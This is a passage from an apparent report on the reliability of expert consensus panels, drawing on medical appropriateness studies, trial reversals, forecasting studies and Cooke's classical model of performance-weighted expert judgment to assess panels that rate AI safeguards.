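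The heart panels agreed with each other in about 95% of scenarios about whether the operation was inappropriate. But raw agreement is a poor guide to reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. Two panels that each approve an operation in 95% of scenarios will mostly agree even if they choose the other 5% at random.

Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If *A* is the share of cases on which two panels agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

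κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Kappa is 0 when the panels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two panels classify 100 scenarios as follows.

| | Panel 2: inappropriate | Panel 2: not inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel 1: inappropriate** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Panel 1: not inappropriate** | 6 | 89 | 95 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two panels agree on 4 + 89 = 93 of the 100 scenarios, so *A* is 0.93. Panel 1 calls 5% of the scenarios inappropriate and Panel 2 calls 10% inappropriate, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. Of the 11 scenarios that at least one panel calls inappropriate, they agree on only four. If each panel called half the scenarios inappropriate, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86.

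The real panels produced both patterns.

| Question | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularisation inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularisation necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

So the heart panels agreed much better on who must have the operation than on who should not, although the raw percentages are almost the same.

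Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to the records of real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% from panel to panel, and the proportion classed as necessary by 20%. For example, if the most lenient panel classed 50 operations in 1,000 as inappropriate, the strictest would class 100 that way. An insurer that refused to pay for inappropriate surgery could turn away twice as many patients with one panel of nine experts as with another. The researchers concluded that the ratings may help to compare populations but should not by themselves decide an individual's care.

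Real patients cluster in a few scenarios, so panels' agreement on scenarios can differ from their agreement on patients. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* describes a similar exercise with 2,894 scenarios, but the researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 actual operations. Three panels could therefore disagree about most scenarios with little effect on patients, or agree about most and still differ on the common cases.

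Shekelle (2001), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method*, used a three-panel comparison of the same two operations to estimate how often the method makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly inappropriate operations that the method flags, and specificity is the share of other operations that it does not flag. He put sensitivity at 68% and specificity at 99% for revascularisation, and at 89% and 86% for hysterectomy. If 100 of 1,000 operations were truly inappropriate, the revascularisation ratings would flag 68 of them and 9 others, for a total of 77. The hysterectomy ratings would flag 89 of them and 126 others, for a total of 215, more than twice the true number. Shekelle therefore concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated the overuse of revascularisation.

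There was no independent record of which operations were inappropriate, so the calculation estimates this from the pattern of the panels' ratings. If all three panels shared a mistaken belief, it would count as correct until a later trial showed it was wrong.

Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) took a more favourable view in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, a review of 37 studies. They reported kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy, which they called moderate to very good. Both ends of that range match the 1998 heart results, so the review may add little new evidence on this point. Its test–retest kappas, which measure how closely repeated ratings of the same scenarios match, are more useful. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for four operations. Some of the disagreement between panels therefore probably comes from people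 who would not give the same answers twice, and changing the panel's members would not remove it.

Fitch and colleagues suspect that panels are more reproducible when they have solid evidence to work from. The evidence on revascularisation was much stronger than the evidence on hysterectomy, and the revascularisation panels had higher raw agreement. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for inappropriate use, at 0.52 for revascularisation and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The revascularisation panels did much better on necessity, but the hysterectomy panels never rated it. The conjecture is plausible, but a comparison of two operations cannot settle it. If it is right, panels on AI safeguards are at a disadvantage, because they have few trials to draw on.

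The three panels for each operation came from the same societies' nominees and had the same mix of professions, so they probably shared most of the common error *b* in the earlier equation. The comparison therefore mainly picked up personal error. To learn how a different pool would have rated the operations, researchers had to change the kinds of people on the panel.

### Who sits on the panel

The most consistent finding is that doctors rate a treatment more favourably if they provide it themselves. Fitch and colleagues, citing work by Kahan and others, report that on mixed panels, doctors who perform a procedure give it the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties, and primary care doctors give it the lowest.

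The same thing happens when whole panels differ. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) compared a single-discipline panel with a multidisciplinary one on spinal manipulation for low back pain. Fitch and colleagues cite it as one of the studies supporting their conclusion that single-discipline panels generally rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do.

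Hutchings and Raine (2006) reviewed this literature in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced* by formal consensus methods in health care. A year later, both worked on a large experiment, *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007). Carpenter and colleagues summarize the earlier work as showing that providers tend to rate their own treatments higher and that ratings show no consistent pattern by nationality. They also point out that many of the earlier analyses treated every rating as an independent observation. If nine doctors each rate 1,000 scenarios, treating the 9,000 ratings as independent makes the results look more precise than they are, because they come from only nine people.

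They avoided this mistake in their own experiment, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. In England, 346 general practitioners and mental health professionals, in 20 groups, rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Some groups contained only general practitioners and others were mixed. For chronic fatigue, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower on the nine-point scale than mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower. They rated antidepressants and brief psychodynamic therapy (a short talking therapy focused on relationships) about 0.3 points higher.

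Most of this fits the idea that people favour what they provide, since general practitioners prescribe antidepressants. But general practitioners do not usually provide psychodynamic therapy. Carpenter and colleagues' recruitment of mental health professionals may explain this anomaly. They found some of them through the database of the British Association of Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapists, whose members are likely to prefer behavioural and cognitive therapies to psychodynamic ones. A group of "mental health professionals" recruited from a society of psychoanalysts might well have given different ratings.

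The gap persisted after the second round. On average, participants closed about 30% of their distance from the group's median, but mental health professionals also moved slightly further in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than general practitioners did. On these estimates, about one point of the original 1.2-point gap would remain.

A one-point difference between panelists' ratings can be enough to change a treatment's label. Suppose that on a nine-member panel, everyone who performs an operation rates it 7 and everyone else rates it 6. If five members perform it, the median is 7 and the operation is labeled appropriate, but if only four do, the median is 6 and it is labeled uncertain. If the two groups had instead rated it 9 and 8, it would be labeled appropriate in both cases. So panel composition matters most for treatments near a boundary between labels, which are presumably the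 ones on which doctors most want advice.

In *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*, Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999) asked health care managers and family doctors in the United Kingdom to rate 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care by post. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned members of each profession to see either everyone's ratings or only those of their own profession. Managers gave significantly higher ratings overall. In the second round, the other profession's ratings influenced people who had seen both sets, as happened with patients and professionals in the later trial by Brookes and colleagues.

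Because feedback was assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that feedback changes ratings. The comparison between managers and doctors is only observational, because people can't be randomly assigned to those jobs. The difference between the two groups may come from what they know, or from what they stand to gain or lose, since managers can use quality indicators to monitor doctors.

Surgeons' preference for surgery is similarly ambiguous. Surgeons may know more about how well an operation works, or they may have become surgeons because they already believed in surgery. They also earn their living from it. A surgeon sees many patients shortly after a successful operation, while a family doctor may see the same patients for years, including those whose pain comes back. The ratings show that these groups differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

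### Panel size and what resampling can show

The first RAND panels had nine members, but Fitch and colleagues say there is "nothing magical about this number". They recommend at least 7 members, for diversity, and probably no more than 15, so that everyone can speak at the meeting. Panels that never meet can be larger. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* (Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 80 studies and found that organisers had invited between 3 and 418 people, with a median of 17.

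A bigger panel reduces the effect of who happens to be chosen, but slowly. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of nine independent ratings has a standard error of 2/√9, or about 0.67 points. Two such panels drawn from the same pool would typically differ by about 0.9 points, easily enough to put some treatments on different sides of a boundary. Halving that difference would take 36 panellists on each panel.

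Panel size can also affect the label because of how disagreement is defined. A common definition requires at least three ratings at each end of the scale for any panel of eight to ten. Three ratings are 38% of a panel of eight but 30% of a panel of ten, so disagreement is harder to register on the smaller panel. A panel of ten that loses two members before the meeting may therefore record less disagreement even if opinion is just as divided.

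*Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005) is the best-known attempt to show that a small panel is enough. The researchers had asked 23 experts to rate 54 items for a patient safety tool on a four-point scale. They used the bootstrap to test whether more experts would have changed the result. A computer draws 23 answers at random from the 23 real ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some experts' answers appear more than once and others not at all. It records the mean and repeats the process, in this case 1,000 and then 2,000 times.

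The results looked very stable. The mean for the first item was 3.64 among the real experts and in both simulations, while the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.12. Akins and colleagues concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives reliable results, and that this validated the tool.

The bootstrap gives a fair estimate of how much this item's mean depends on who happened to be on the panel. If the 23 experts were a random sample, a second random panel's mean would typically differ by about 0.17 points. But the simulated averages would centre on the panel's own average whoever had answered, because they are drawn from the same 23 answers. The fall in the standard deviation also doesn't mean that a larger panel would agree more, since 0.12 is the spread of the simulated averages, not of the experts' opinions. The textbook formula gives the same figure without a simulation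 (0.57/√23 ≈ 0.12).

But the 23 panelists were not a random sample. About 100 people in the United States met the researchers' criteria, and the researchers stopped recruiting once 23 had agreed to take part. They recruited examiners for the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, senior administrators of health care institutions that had won national or state quality awards, and people whom these two groups recommended. The panel was to build a safety tool around the Baldrige award's criteria, so a safety expert who thought those criteria useless would have been unlikely to be invited. A resample can include only the original 23. Resampling can therefore estimate *σ*²/*n* in the earlier equation, but not the shared error *b*.

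Only people from outside the original pool can supply that information, and published reports often give little detail on how organisers filled the panel. In the review by Boulkedid and colleagues, 9% of the studies reported the panellists' years of experience and 39% reported response rates for every round. For the groups that met in person, Carpenter and colleagues got first-round ratings from only 5.8% of the general practitioners they invited. In *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, Bock, Bammert and colleagues (2025) sent 239 emails through their professional networks to fill ten seats, and eight panellists completed the final round. Some of those emails went to medical societies, so the number of emails per seat is not a refusal rate. Still, nobody knows whether the doctors who didn't reply would have given the same ratings.

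### Whether a mixed panel should agree

Defenders of mixed panels can reply that disagreement may be something these panels are meant to reveal, rather than a defect. Shekelle lists among the method's founding ideas that every clinical discipline involved in a patient's care has something to contribute. On this view, surgeons, cardiologists and family doctors represent different and legitimate concerns, and there is no reason to expect them to converge. If a panel with a different mix of disciplines gives different ratings, that reflects its members' different concerns and is not a failure of reproducibility.

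The method partly allows for this. Panellists don't have to agree, and a badly split panel produces the label "uncertain" instead of a compromise. Organisers also choose panellists from the professions that make the treatment decision. A Spanish panel on heart surgery included surgeons and cardiologists but no internists (specialists in general adult medicine), who take no part in these decisions in Spain. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates consisted entirely of urologists for a similar reason.

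The reply holds only for the value judgment in a rating, such as whether relief from chest pain is worth a 2% risk of dying in surgery. If the surgeons believe the risk is 1% and the family doctors believe it is 4%, at least one group is wrong, however legitimate its concerns. A score from 1 to 9 doesn't show whether the groups disagree about values or about the size of the risk, much like the combined score in Gordon's example. Organisers could ask for the risk separately and publish each profession's median, which would show readers where the professions disagree.

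If seats represent interests, it also matters who gets one. In the review by Boulkedid and colleagues, 40 studies included more than one type of stakeholder, but only eight of those included patients. Fitch and colleagues advise organisers to avoid highly domineering people and those known to have "rigid views on the subject matter". Following this advice probably makes for a better meeting, but it may well exclude a doctor who has argued for years that the operation does not work. Some of the panel's agreement will then result from the choice of members, made before anyone has rated a scenario.

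## Medical consensus compared with later trials

Randomised trials can reveal mistakes that comparing two panels would miss because both panels made them. Doctors often recommend a treatment for years before anyone runs a large trial of it, so researchers can use the trial to check whether the experts were right.

### The carotid surgery panel

The most encouraging comparison is for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed neck artery to prevent strokes. A panel using the RAND/UCLA method rated the operation in 1984, when only one randomised trial existed, so the panellists had to rely mainly on weaker studies and their own experience. Researchers published six more trials over the next 14 years.

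*Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the panel's ratings with the trial results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. If the ratings had been little better than guesses, the trials should have refuted some.

The 44-to-nil result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single trial can settle many scenarios. For example, a 1991 North American trial found that surgery helped patients with symptoms and a severely narrowed artery, which bears on every scenario describing such a patient. If the 44 scenarios were independent tests, a panel that got 7% of its ratings wrong would have had a 4% chance of seeing none refuted. If they amount to six tests, one for each trial, a panel that got 39% wrong would still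 have had a 5% chance.

The trials also did not settle the scenarios behind the other 70% of operations, which may well be the harder ones. Matching trial results to scenarios also took judgment, and Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that two of the three people who did it, Chassin and Park, had helped to develop the method.

The same panel did less well when asked to estimate probabilities. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked the panellists to estimate the chance of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without the operation, for 45 of the scenarios. The researchers then calculated how appropriate surgery would be if those estimates were right, and compared the results with each panellist's original ratings. The two rankings were significantly and positively correlated for only two of the eight panellists, and the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45.

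One reason was that the doctors expected seriously ill patients to do badly whether or not they had surgery. Suppose a doctor puts a very sick patient's risk of a stroke at 20% without surgery and 19% with it, and a healthier patient's at 8% and 4%. By her estimates, the healthier patient gains four times as much, but she may still give surgery a higher rating for the sicker one, who seems to need it more.

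For common scenarios, the doctors' estimates of patients' relative risk matched the observed stroke rates very well. But their estimates of how much surgery would help often contradicted their own ratings, and the trials supported the ratings, not those estimates. An official who asks a panel how much a safeguard would reduce a risk is also asking it to estimate the effect of an intervention.

A panel's judgment about an operation in general can also be wrong for the operation as patients actually receive it. In *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991) studied patients in three parts of the United States and found that 9.8% had died within 30 days or left hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. They concluded that at that complication rate the operation would almost certainly do more harm than good, even for patients whom the panel considered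 appropriate.

### How long strong recommendations last

One operation is a small sample, but Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) studied a whole specialty. They tracked the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines, those that tell doctors they should give a treatment, from one version to the next. The American College of Cardiology, one of the two bodies that issue the guidelines, gives the totals in *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). Of 619 such recommendations published between 1998 and 2007, later committees kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and omitted 67 (11%). The share kept ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another.

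Recommendations based on expert opinion were among the least durable, with 74% surviving. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of not surviving were about three times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those based on several randomised trials. Given the 74% figure, this implies that roughly 90% of recommendations based on several trials survived. Recommendations based on a single trial or on observational data did no better than those based on opinion after the same adjustment.

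Survival is only a rough proxy for accuracy. A committee may drop a sound recommendation because a better treatment has arrived, or keep a bad one because nobody has tested it. Opinion-based recommendations are probably more likely to go untested, so the 74% may overstate their accuracy.

Committees also don't seem to become much more cautious when the evidence is weak. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review covering 2013 to 2024, compared several areas of cardiology. In some of them, including valve disease and heart rhythm disorders, only 3–9% of recommendations had the highest grade of evidence. Except for rhythm disorders, committees still made their strongest recommendations about as often in these areas as in others.

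### A practice that failed its trial

A more direct test is to look for trials that contradicted what doctors were already doing. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals, mostly published between 2003 and 2017. It counted 396 medical reversals, which are trials that found an established practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. That is 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices, which cannot be reversed, so the better figure is 24% of the remaining 1,644.

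One of the 396 concerns people who have just had a stroke. They often can't move much, so blood clots may form in their legs. National stroke guidelines recommended tight elastic stockings to prevent the clots.

The experts' agreement was understandable. German doctors had noticed in the late nineteenth century that clots in surface veins disappeared under compression bandages. Hospitals had used compression stockings since the 1930s, and their use became widespread after a favourable trial in 2000. But hardly anyone had tested the stockings in patients with a recent stroke.

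A trial published in 2009 did so with about 2,500 patients, and half of them got thigh-length stockings in addition to routine care.

| | Stockings | No stockings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,265 | 1,262 |
| Clots in the deep veins | 126 (10%) | 133 (10.5%) |
| Adverse events | 64 (5%) | 16 (1%) |

For every 1,000 patients, this means about six fewer clots and 38 more adverse events. The reduction in clots could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 29 fewer clots to 18 more.

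The experts probably all mistakenly assumed that an effect seen in other patients would carry over to these ones. They had little reason to doubt this, because the mechanism was plausible and doctors had decades of experience with the stockings. A second panel would very likely have made the same recommendation for the same reasons, so this is an example of the common error *b* in the earlier equation.

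Some of the other reversals are less convincing. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include nicotine patches for pregnant smokers because 9.4% of the women with patches quit, against 7.6% with a placebo, which was not a significant difference. But the trial's margin of error included nearly double the odds of quitting with patches. They also include yearly mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial where deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, with a margin of error from 34% lower to 4% higher. These trials failed to show a benefit, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

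### Which practices get tested

Medical practices that reach a trial are likely to be more doubtful than the rest, because researchers rarely spend millions testing something nobody questions, and many ethics committees would not let them withhold a treatment everyone believes in. The trial results therefore don't show that a quarter of everything medical experts recommend is ineffective.

The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

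| | Practices in use | Of these, ineffective | Tested in trials | Tested and ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Trusted | 900 | 45 | 40 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **85** | **100** | **26** |

Here 26% of the tested practices fail, although only 8.5% of all practices are ineffective. The trials identify 26 of the 85 ineffective practices, and the other 59 remain in use, including 43 that doctors trust. So the reversal rate probably exaggerates how often experts are wrong, but a count of known reversals misses the mistakes that are still in use.

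The rate also varies by type of journal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%, about half the rate in the general journals. Editors may contribute to the difference, since those at famous general journals have more reason to publish a trial that overturns common practice than one that supports it.

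Delphi panels also have a selection problem, because organisers ask them about safeguards whose value is in dispute rather than widely accepted ones such as passwords. This makes the higher figure more relevant than it first appears, since disputed safeguards resemble the doubted practices in the table more than the trusted ones.

Few of these recommendations came from anything like a Delphi. Guideline committees usually meet and draft a text together, without anonymous rounds. Herrera-Perez and colleagues could count a practice as established because some doctors used it outside trials, even if no committee was involved. The reversals are therefore evidence that informed medical opinion can be wrong about effects, but not about whether a Delphi would have been wrong less often. Of the studies so far, only the carotid comparison tests a Delphi-type panel against trials, and that panel did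 well.

### Forecasting the result before the trial ends

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting experts' forecasts while a trial is still running and scoring all of them when it ends. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues did this with 137 specialists in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, 2021). Each specialist estimated the probability that each of five trials in their own field would meet its main goal.

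Benjamin and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the trial succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Average individual oncologist | 0.29 |
| Oncologists' combined forecast | 0.25 |
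| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Algorithm using past success rates | 0.19 |

The average oncologist did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Combining the forecasts brought the score level with that baseline, but this gain does not require the group to know anything. For any trial with outcome *o*, if the forecasts *f* have mean *m* and variance *v*, then

average of (*f* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + *v*.

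The mean forecast always scores better than the forecasters do on average, unless they all give the same number. If Benjamin and colleagues' combined forecast was close to a simple mean, the improvement of 0.04 just reflects the spread of the oncologists' forecasts, which typically differed from their mean by about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.04).

The oncologists had a good sense of how often trials succeed. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. A standard measure of this ability is the chance that a successful trial got a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one, and guessing would score 0.5. Individual oncologists scored 0.52, and the combined forecast scored 0.43.

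The study covered a limited number of trials, and the margin of error on the combined Brier score ran from 0.16 to 0.36. A different set of trials might have made the same oncologists look skilled. Funders had also considered these trials worth running, and their results were uncertain beforehand. Hopeless drugs seldom reach such trials, so oncologists who can't rank the treatments that do may still be good at telling a promising drug from a hopeless one.

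A larger study suggests that the extra knowledge of people who run trials helps them forecast the results. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked lead investigators to forecast their own trials soon after registering them. For the 104 trials with a known main result, a successful trial had a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one. But the investigators expected 60% of the trials to succeed, and 43% did. This optimism offset the benefit of their knowledge, leaving them with a Brier score of 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for every trial.

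The investigators were much worse at predicting practical matters. On average they gave the trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Only one in six of the investigators the researchers approached replied, so the figures may not describe investigators in general. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution when asking AI developers how well their own safeguards will work. Developers may be the best people to judge which of two filters is stronger and still overrate both.

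Newer studies have also tested expert predictions outside drugs and surgery. For *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024), researchers asked 163 people with doctorates in the social sciences to predict how well different text messages would encourage Americans to get a COVID-19 booster. Some messages offered a free ride to the pharmacy. The experts expected the rides to work well, but the offer added nothing to the effect of the reminders. Like the stockings, the rides had an obvious mechanism, since they made it easier to get to the pharmacy.

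The closest parallel in AI is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Researchers asked 25 specialists in language processing to compare 45 pairs of research ideas and say which idea in each pair had worked better when tested. Five specialists judged each pair together, spending more than 45 minutes on it in total between them. They picked the better idea 49% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model that the researchers had trained for the task was right 64% of the time, so it was probably possible to do better than chance. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, and 45 is a small sample.

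No one has found a reliable substitute for running the trial, either. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used 7,207 registered trials to test whether computer models could predict a medical trial's results from its protocol. Language models had modest success but were overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the true result 90% of the time but did so only 58–70% of the time.

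### From treatments to AI safeguards

Experts who judge AI safeguards usually reason as the advocates of compression stockings did, from a plausible mechanism and from experience with something similar. A panel might expect closer monitoring of AI systems to prevent serious incidents because staff would notice trouble sooner. Doctors expected a similar benefit from the pulmonary artery catheter, a thin tube that measures pressures near the heart. According to Herrera-Perez and colleagues, a 2005 trial in patients with heart failure found that the catheter raised the rate of adverse events from 11.5% to 21.9% and did not give patients more days alive and out of hospital. Because more information may not improve outcomes, a panel on monitoring should estimate how many problems the monitor would detect, how often staff would act on an alert, and whether acting would help.

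The medical error rates don't apply to expert judgments about AI safeguards. A cardiologist has seen hundreds of patients recover or die after a treatment, but hardly anyone has seen an AI safeguard prevent a catastrophe or fail to prevent one. Later trials also correct some medical mistakes. AI has few comparable trials, apart from tests of particular filters and rare exceptions such as a laboratory trial on biological risk whose result experts tried to forecast. If most experts are wrong about a licensing rule, there may never be a trial that shows it, so the lack of a reversal wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

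Fitch and colleagues warn that appropriateness ratings go out of date as techniques and evidence develop, which matters for AI safeguards because they also have to work in conditions that change quickly. Carotid surgery has since become an example. A trial published in 1995 favoured the operation for patients with a narrowed carotid artery but no symptoms. Sobreira and Lujan's *CREST-2 and ECST-2* (2026) points out that drug treatment has improved substantially since then. Radcliffe Vascular's *CREST-2* reports that when researchers repeated the comparison with modern drugs, 3.7% of patients who had surgery and 5.3% of those who did not had a stroke or death that met the trial's definition over four years, a difference that was not statistically significant. The European Society of Cardiology's *CREST 2 new evidence in asymptomatic carotid artery stenosis management* reports that in a parallel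 trial, stenting, a newer procedure that holds the artery open, did reduce the rate, from 6.0% to 2.8%.

That change took thirty years in carotid surgery, but AI developers replace their models several times a year, and attackers look for ways around safeguards. A panel that estimates how much a filter helps needs to specify which models and kinds of attack the estimate covers, or nobody will be able to tell when it is out of date.

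## Experts weighted by their answers to test questions

In medicine it often took decades to find out which experts were right. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology devised a way to check experts before relying on them. In his classical model, a type of structured expert elicitation, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions of interest. Those who do well on the test questions get more weight in the panel's combined answer. Since the late 1980s, analysts have applied the model to subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes, invasive fish and food poisoning.

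According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that becomes known later. The experts should know how unsure they are, but they don't need to know the answer. For example, one panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016 (the answer was 200).

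### How the scoring works

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first (her 5th percentile), a 50% chance of falling below the second (her median) and a 95% chance of falling below the third (her 95th percentile). These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, then over many questions the true answers will fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

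*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formulas. Let *N* be the number of test questions, *pᵢ* the probability of interval *i*, and *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell into it. The expert's departure from perfect calibration is

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that her probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

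Calibration alone would reward experts for very wide ranges, so there is also an information score. The analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true one, with a margin (usually 10%) at each end. If *rᵢ* is the share of this range that the expert's interval *i* covers, her information score for the question is

*I* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*),

and the analyst averages it over all the questions. Narrower ranges score higher, and doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

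An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score.

Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of attacks each of ten filters blocked in unpublished tests. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the analyst's range is 0 to 100 for every filter, the cut-off is 0.05, and each expert's information score for the first filter equals her average for all ten.

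| | Engineer | Auditor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles for the first filter | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | 75, 80, 85 |
| True answers in each interval | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| *D* | 2.1 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 21% | 79% | 0% |

For the auditor, *D* = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.9. Her intervals for the first filter cover 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the range, which gives an information score of 0.56. The researcher has by far the highest information score, but six of the ten true answers fell outside the researcher's 90% ranges, compared with the one that a well-calibrated expert would expect. Even without a cut-off, the researcher's weight would be only 0.5%, because calibration scores vary much more than information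 scores.

Ten questions are enough to show that the researcher is poorly calibrated, but not to rank the auditor and the engineer. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.55 and 0.83 are both ordinary scores for such an expert. If one more true answer had fallen just below the auditor's 5th percentile, her calibration score would have dropped to 0.31 and her weight to 58%.

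The analyst combines the answers by averaging the experts' probability distributions rather than their percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, illustrate why with an example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability between 0 and 11. On the question about ground beef, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution, weighted or not, was close to the true figure of 200.

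### Whether the weights help on new questions

Testing experts is worthwhile because most of them do badly. Of 530 experts in studies since 2006, only 140 had calibration scores above 5%, the usual threshold in hypothesis testing. In most studies one or two experts passed, but the others can outvote them if the panel weights everyone equally.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 expert panels that had used the model under contract. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally on the test questions. Clemen asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether it would also do better on other questions. The analyst had used the same test questions to choose the weights and to judge them, so even weights that reflected only luck would have looked good. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised.

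Clemen checked 14 of the studies differently. He left out one test question, set the weights using the rest, and scored the combined answer on the omitted question, then repeated this for every question. Weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies, and chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that testing performance weighting by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining flips are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's, so the first expert gets four times the weight. The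 combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so weighting scores worse than it should in both cases.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored those weights on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. They did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015.

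| | Scored on the same questions | Scored on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which weighting beat equal weights | 32 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Average ratio of weighted to equal-weight score | 3.36 | 1.44 |

Clemen was right that the original comparison overstated the method's advantage, but some of it remains. If the two methods were equally good, weighting would do better in 26 or more of 33 studies about once in a thousand tries. The ratio varied widely, from 7.5 for a panel on errors by flight crews to 0.44 for one on how well surgical procedures work. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and weighting did better in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63.

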